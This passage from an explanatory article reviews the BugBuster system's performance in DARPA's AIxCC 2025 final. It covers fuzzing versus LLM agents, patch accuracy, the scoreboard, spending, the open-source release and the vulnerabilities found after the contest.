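Fuzzing found 30 of the 40 C bugs but only 4 of the 23 Java bugs. The Java programs often needed inputs with a complicated structure, such as XML, and had poorer starting seeds. Several of the Java bugs also made a program run forever or exhaust its memory, and fuzzers handle such bugs badly. The C result probably overstates how well fuzzing works, since the organizers had made many of the C bugs easy to trigger in order to test patching and deduplication instead.

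This suggests that fuzzing, which BugBuster relied on to produce its PoVs, worked well for the final's C tasks but poorly for Java. BugBuster's PoV points in the final fit this pattern, with 49.1 from C and 21.1 from Java. It added other techniques to plain fuzzing, including LLM-written seeds and slicing, so it could have outperformed the baseline. The finalists together found 22 bugs that the baseline missed, which Zhang and colleagues credit mainly to LLMs. Fifteen of those bugs were in delta scans, where an LLM could read the code change and work out an input that would trigger the bug.

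In the patching test, Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, received a working PoV and the crash report for each of 63 bugs. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For 53 of the bugs, at least one of its patches passed the build, PoV and functional tests. Two reviewers then checked the patches by hand and found a correct one for only 33 bugs. The patches for the other 20, or 38% of the 53, were wrong. A simple agent built for security patches did slightly worse, with 31 correct and 26 wrong.

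Some of the wrong patches limited how many times a loop could run instead of fixing the mistake that made it endless. A patch for an image library stopped the crash but produced wrong colors at the edges of pictures. These patches had passed stricter checks than BugBuster's own, which left out the functional tests.

### Fuzzing against a newer LLM agent

*CRSBench Results*, a larger 2026 comparison from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), is less favorable to fuzzing. It covers 304 bugs, with three eight-hour trials per task. The projects' own fuzzers found 80 of the bugs. Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 and basic instructions found 244, at an average LLM cost of $17 per trial. The agent found all but six of the bugs that the fuzzers found, plus 170 others.

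The agent found 47 of 51 bugs from the AIxCC final with Opus 4.6, but only 23 with the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus 4.6 did not exist when the team built BugBuster, so the comparison is better evidence about building a fuzzing-first system in 2026 than about the team's decision in 2025. It does support lkmidas's later view that the team had underrated designs based mainly on LLMs.

None of these experiments ran BugBuster. In the baseline tests on the final's bugs, the fuzzers ran only on harnesses that could reach a planted bug, while a CRS had to divide its machines among as many as 55 harnesses in one project. The patching agents in those tests received PoVs that a CRS had to find for itself, and they did not have to avoid duplicates.

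The finalists lost points because of this difference. Zhang and colleagues list nine bugs that their simple agents could patch but no finalist did, including one in the network analyzer Wireshark. Team Atlanta's system contained the same simple security agent that had patched the Wireshark bug in the laboratory, but it allowed only 30 minutes per bug, and building Wireshark took most of that time.

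## Scores in the 2025 final, the open-source release and later use

In the scored round, BugBuster proved 41 vulnerabilities, two fewer than the winning system, but had three accurate patches. It finished sixth of seven with 105.03 points.

Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, presented this scoreboard at DEF CON in August 2025:

| Team | Total | PoVs | Patches | SARIF | Bundles | Accurate submissions |
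|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | 79.71 | 171.10 | 5.99 | 136.38 | 91.27% |
| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | 52.49 | 101.21 | 1.00 | 65.29 | 89.33% |
| Theori | 210.68 | 58.12 | 110.34 | 4.97 | 53.57 | 44.44% |
| All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | 54.81 | 77.60 | 6.52 | 28.28 | 53.77% |
| Shellphish | 135.89 | 47.94 | 54.31 | 8.47 | 25.29 | 94.83% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 105.03 | 70.37 | 14.22 | 9.80 | 10.97 | 89.23% |
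| Lacrosse | 9.59 | 1.68 | 5.43 | 0.00 | 3.62 | 42.86% |

The four component scores leave out the accuracy multiplier, so they add up to more than the total. The multiplier lowered BugBuster's score by 0.33 points and Theori's by 16.32. Without that reduction, Theori would have placed second.

BugBuster came second for PoVs, first for SARIF judgments and sixth for both patches and bundles. Only the top three teams won prizes, which were $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

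### The bugs it found

Zhang and colleagues give the number of PoVs that counted for each team and the share that were accurate. Only one PoV per vulnerability can count as accurate, so these figures show how many different vulnerabilities each system proved. The points in this table also come from their study and, unlike DARPA's, include the accuracy penalty.

| Team | Vulnerabilities proved | PoV points, C | PoV points, Java |
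|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 52.6 | 27.0 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug (BugBuster) | 41 | 49.1 | 21.1 |
| Theori | 34 | 22.7 | 31.6 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 31.0 | 21.3 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 22.6 | 29.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 31.4 | 16.5 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |

BugBuster nearly matched Team Atlanta in C, and both were far ahead of everyone else. Part of the reason is that their systems kept running, and 42-b3yond-6ug's decision to put stability first seems to have helped. The organizers released the tasks in seven phases, and Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase and Theori's none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 PoVs for a single bug, then ran out of resources and crashed. BugBuster was still working in the last phase, since it answered all 13 SARIF reports, five of which the organizers sent in that phase. The later phases also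 included most of the Wireshark bugs, many of which an ordinary fuzzer could find.

The Java results allow a fairer comparison of the methods, because the organizers released all but one of the planted Java bugs in the first two phases, when most of the systems were still running. BugBuster came fifth in Java, with a third fewer PoV points than Theori. Its 21.1 points represent at least 11 vulnerabilities, since a PoV earns at most 2 points. In the laboratory, ordinary fuzzing had found only 4 of the 23 planted Java bugs. However, BugBuster's total may include unplanted flaws, of which the finalists together found 25, more than half of them in Java.

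BugBuster also scored later than Team Atlanta. Its accurate PoVs earned 1.72 points on average, which corresponds to submission after about 28% of a task's time, compared with 1.85 points and about 15% for Team Atlanta. Duplicates may explain some of the gap, since only the last PoV for each bug scored.

Across all four kinds of submission, BugBuster earned 75.4 points in C and 29.7 in Java.

### SARIF judgments and awards

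BugBuster judged 10 of the 13 SARIF reports correctly, one more than Shellphish. It earned 9.80 of a possible 10 points for those answers, so on average it used about 4% of the time allowed.

This is weak evidence that BugBuster was good at judging reports. Eight of the 13 reports were correct, so labeling every report "correct" would have gotten eight right. Much of BugBuster's lead over the higher-placed teams came from answering more reports. Team Atlanta answered eight and got six right, while Trail of Bits answered one.

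DARPA gave each finalist two light-hearted awards. BugBuster received "Czar of the SARIF" for the most correct judgments and "Giant Slayer" for scoring on a codebase of more than five million lines. That codebase was presumably Wireshark, which Zhang and colleagues count at 4.9 million lines, excluding comments and blank lines.

### The missing patches

Only four of BugBuster's patches counted as accurate or inaccurate, and three were accurate. Team Atlanta had 37 counted patches and Trail of Bits had 24. All four of BugBuster's bundles were correct, so one patch probably fixed two bugs.

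Zhang and colleagues attribute the low patch score to a bug in BugBuster's patch submission system, but they do not describe what the bug did. They cite an open letter that the team published in 2025, so the explanation relies largely on the team's own account.

The scores are consistent with this explanation, though. If the patch agent had mostly written bad patches, many should have counted as inaccurate, as happened to Theori (20 of 63 patches accurate) and Fuzzing Brain (14 of 60). The exception is patches that fail the functional tests, which do not count at all. BugBuster did not run those tests itself, but such failures were rare in PatchAgent's laboratory tests, so they are unlikely to account for nearly all of BugBuster's missing patches.

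The team wrote the patch submitter in a rush and could have missed a serious fault. However, lkmidas described the rush before he knew the results, and Zhang and colleagues do not name it as the cause.

Zhang and his co-authors have a stake in how people see the contest, since they include members of Team Atlanta and people from SIFT, the company behind Lacrosse. Three others, Jeff Huang, Ze Sheng and Qingxiao Xu, belong to the Fuzzing Brain team and presented its retrospective, *All You Need Is a Fuzzing Brain*. No author lists an affiliation with a university on BugBuster's team. The study's scores agree with DARPA's, and the finalist teams reviewed the relevant parts of the study before submission.

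### What the fault may have cost

BugBuster's three accurate patches earned an average of 4.74 points each. Seven more of the same value, each correctly bundled with an average PoV, would have added about 56 points and moved BugBuster up to fourth place.

A rough estimate of the full loss assumes that BugBuster would have earned as many patch points per PoV point as another finalist did. The following table multiplies BugBuster's 70.37 PoV points by the ratio for each of the five teams that placed above it. It uses DARPA's component scores and leaves BugBuster's other points unchanged.

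| Ratio taken from | Patch points per PoV point | BugBuster's patch points | BugBuster's total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shellphish | 1.13 | 79.7 | 170.5 | 4th |
| Fuzzing Brain | 1.42 | 99.6 | 190.4 | 4th |
| Theori | 1.90 | 133.6 | 224.4 | 2nd |
| Trail of Bits | 1.93 | 135.7 | 226.5 | 2nd |
| Team Atlanta | 2.15 | 151.1 | 241.9 | 2nd |

These totals leave out the bundle points that extra patches would have earned. Including those points, scaled in the same way, raises the totals to about 197 at Shellphish's ratios, still fourth place, and about 303 at Trail of Bits', still second.

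The estimate assumes that the fault was the only thing holding back BugBuster's patches, that they would have been about as good as the other team's, and that the extra submissions would not have changed the accuracy penalty. It also assumes that the bugs BugBuster found were about as hard to patch as the other team's.

BugBuster's patches may well have been worse. The system skipped the functional tests, and lkmidas thought its patch agent might be weaker than those of teams that used more advanced static analysis or separate LLM agents to gather context. The ratios for Theori and Fuzzing Brain are also a poor comparison for BugBuster, because those systems could submit patches for bugs they had not proved.

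Shellphish's ratio is therefore not a lower limit. But BugBuster had proved so many bugs that even modest success at patching them would probably have lifted it above sixth place. If its patches were as good as Trail of Bits', the fault may also have cost the team the $3 million second prize.

### Spending

BugBuster spent $38,700 on computing and $1,100 on LLMs, according to Trail of Bits (2025). That is 46% of its computing budget and 2% of its LLM credit. Of the seven finalists, only Lacrosse spent less on LLMs. BugBuster's most-used models were GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

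Trail of Bits spent almost the same total, $39,600, but more than half went to LLMs. Its cost per point was $181, compared with $379 for BugBuster, $263 for Team Atlanta and $151 for Theori, the lowest.

Most of BugBuster's disadvantage comes from the missing patches. With the totals estimated above, it would have paid about $233 per point at Shellphish's ratio and $176 at Trail of Bits'. Total spending per proved vulnerability was about $970 for BugBuster, $940 for Theori, $1,410 for Trail of Bits and $2,400 for Team Atlanta. This comparison slightly favors BugBuster, because the other teams' totals include more LLM spending, some of which paid for patches.

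Almost $49,000 of BugBuster's LLM credit went unused, perhaps partly because the team had limited how many LLM agents ran at once.

### The open-source release

DARPA planned to release all seven systems as open source under licenses approved by the Open Source Initiative. Four came out on August 8, 2025, the day DARPA announced the winners. Under Carney's schedule, BugBuster and Lacrosse were to be released on August 24.

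AIxCC's archive links to the code on GitHub for BugBuster, the competition server and the scoring program. BugBuster is probably under the MIT License, which permits almost any use, because DARPA's scoring guide has an MIT License file as an appendix.

BugBuster was still not easy to use after its code was published. In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the released code of all seven finalists. They counted 16 container images in BugBuster, each a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. Shellphish's system had 53 and Theori's had one.

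Chin and colleagues found that BugBuster could not run from start to finish on a single machine. Its setup files are still written for a cluster in Azure, and the competition's Azure environment shut down after the final. Someone with a suitable cluster might get BugBuster running, especially with the released competition server, but a software maintainer is unlikely to go to that trouble.

Team Atlanta's and Lacrosse's systems had the same limitation. Trail of Bits, Theori and Fuzzing Brain had released standalone versions that run outside the contest, and Shellphish had written a guide to running its system locally.

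The researchers also found that none of the seven systems had components that others could separate and combine with another team's. Anyone who wanted to use BugBuster's seed generator with Team Atlanta's fuzzers would have had to rebuild one inside the other. In *OSS-CRS*, a talk at an OpenSSF event, Chin (2026) called the released systems "largely unmaintained" and marked only two of the seven as active.

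### The parts ported to OSS-CRS

Chin and other members of Team Atlanta built OSS-CRS, a framework for running such systems on an ordinary computer. A user chooses a project in the OSS-Fuzz format and one or more CRSs. The framework runs each CRS in its own containers, with fixed limits on processor cores, memory and LLM spending.

The CRSs communicate indirectly. Each puts its seeds, PoVs and patches in a folder, and a shared service copies them to the others. One CRS can therefore generate seeds for another's fuzzer, and a third can patch the bugs that the fuzzer finds.

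Chin and colleagues first moved three bug-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system to OSS-CRS, each of which took between one and a little over four days of one person's work. They ran the system on eight open-source projects, with 16 processor cores, up to 24 hours and $50 of LLM credit for each project. It found ten previously unknown bugs, three of high severity. When they published these results, they had not yet moved any part of BugBuster.

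OpenSSF, which now hosts the framework, lists 39 components for it. Two of them, 42-seedgen and 42-directed, are from BugBuster and are listed under bug finding. Their names match the LLM seed generator and the directed fuzzers for delta scans. None of the bug-fixing components carries the team's name.

This lets researchers test the two parts separately, which the contest did not allow because it scored only whole systems. For example, a researcher could run the same fuzzer with and without 42-seedgen's seeds and compare the bugs it finds. OpenSSF's benchmark, CRSBench, accepts any CRS that works with the framework.

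### Vulnerabilities found after the contest

DARPA and ARPA-H offered each finalist team another $200,000 to put its system to use on critical software. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future*, an article for OpenSSF, that 42-b3yond-6ug has since extended its CRS and found 22 vulnerabilities with it. Twelve are in the Linux kernel and related components. The other ten are in ordinary applications, including Eclipse Mosquitto, which passes messages between connected devices, and OpenLDAP, a directory server that organizations use to store user accounts.

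The kernel was not part of the final, so those twelve finds are evidence about the extended system, not the version that competed.

Woeste doesn't report how many of 42-b3yond-6ug's 22 finds were confirmed or patched, so it is harder to tell how much they matter. She does give these figures for two other teams. Fuzzing Brain's system found 62 vulnerabilities after the contest, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta found 25, with nine fixed and another eight confirmed.

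Confirmation matters because a reproducible crash is not always a security problem. The seven finalists' systems reported 27 possible real flaws during the final, and the security company Ada Logics reproduced all of them, but the affected projects don't consider some of them vulnerabilities. The Apache POI project, which maintains a Java library for Microsoft Office files, warns users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so a bug that only causes an exception does not qualify. Other projects had already fixed the flaws before Ada Logics reproduced them.

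The team is also building a platform for training and evaluating AI models and agents, which Woeste expected it to release soon.
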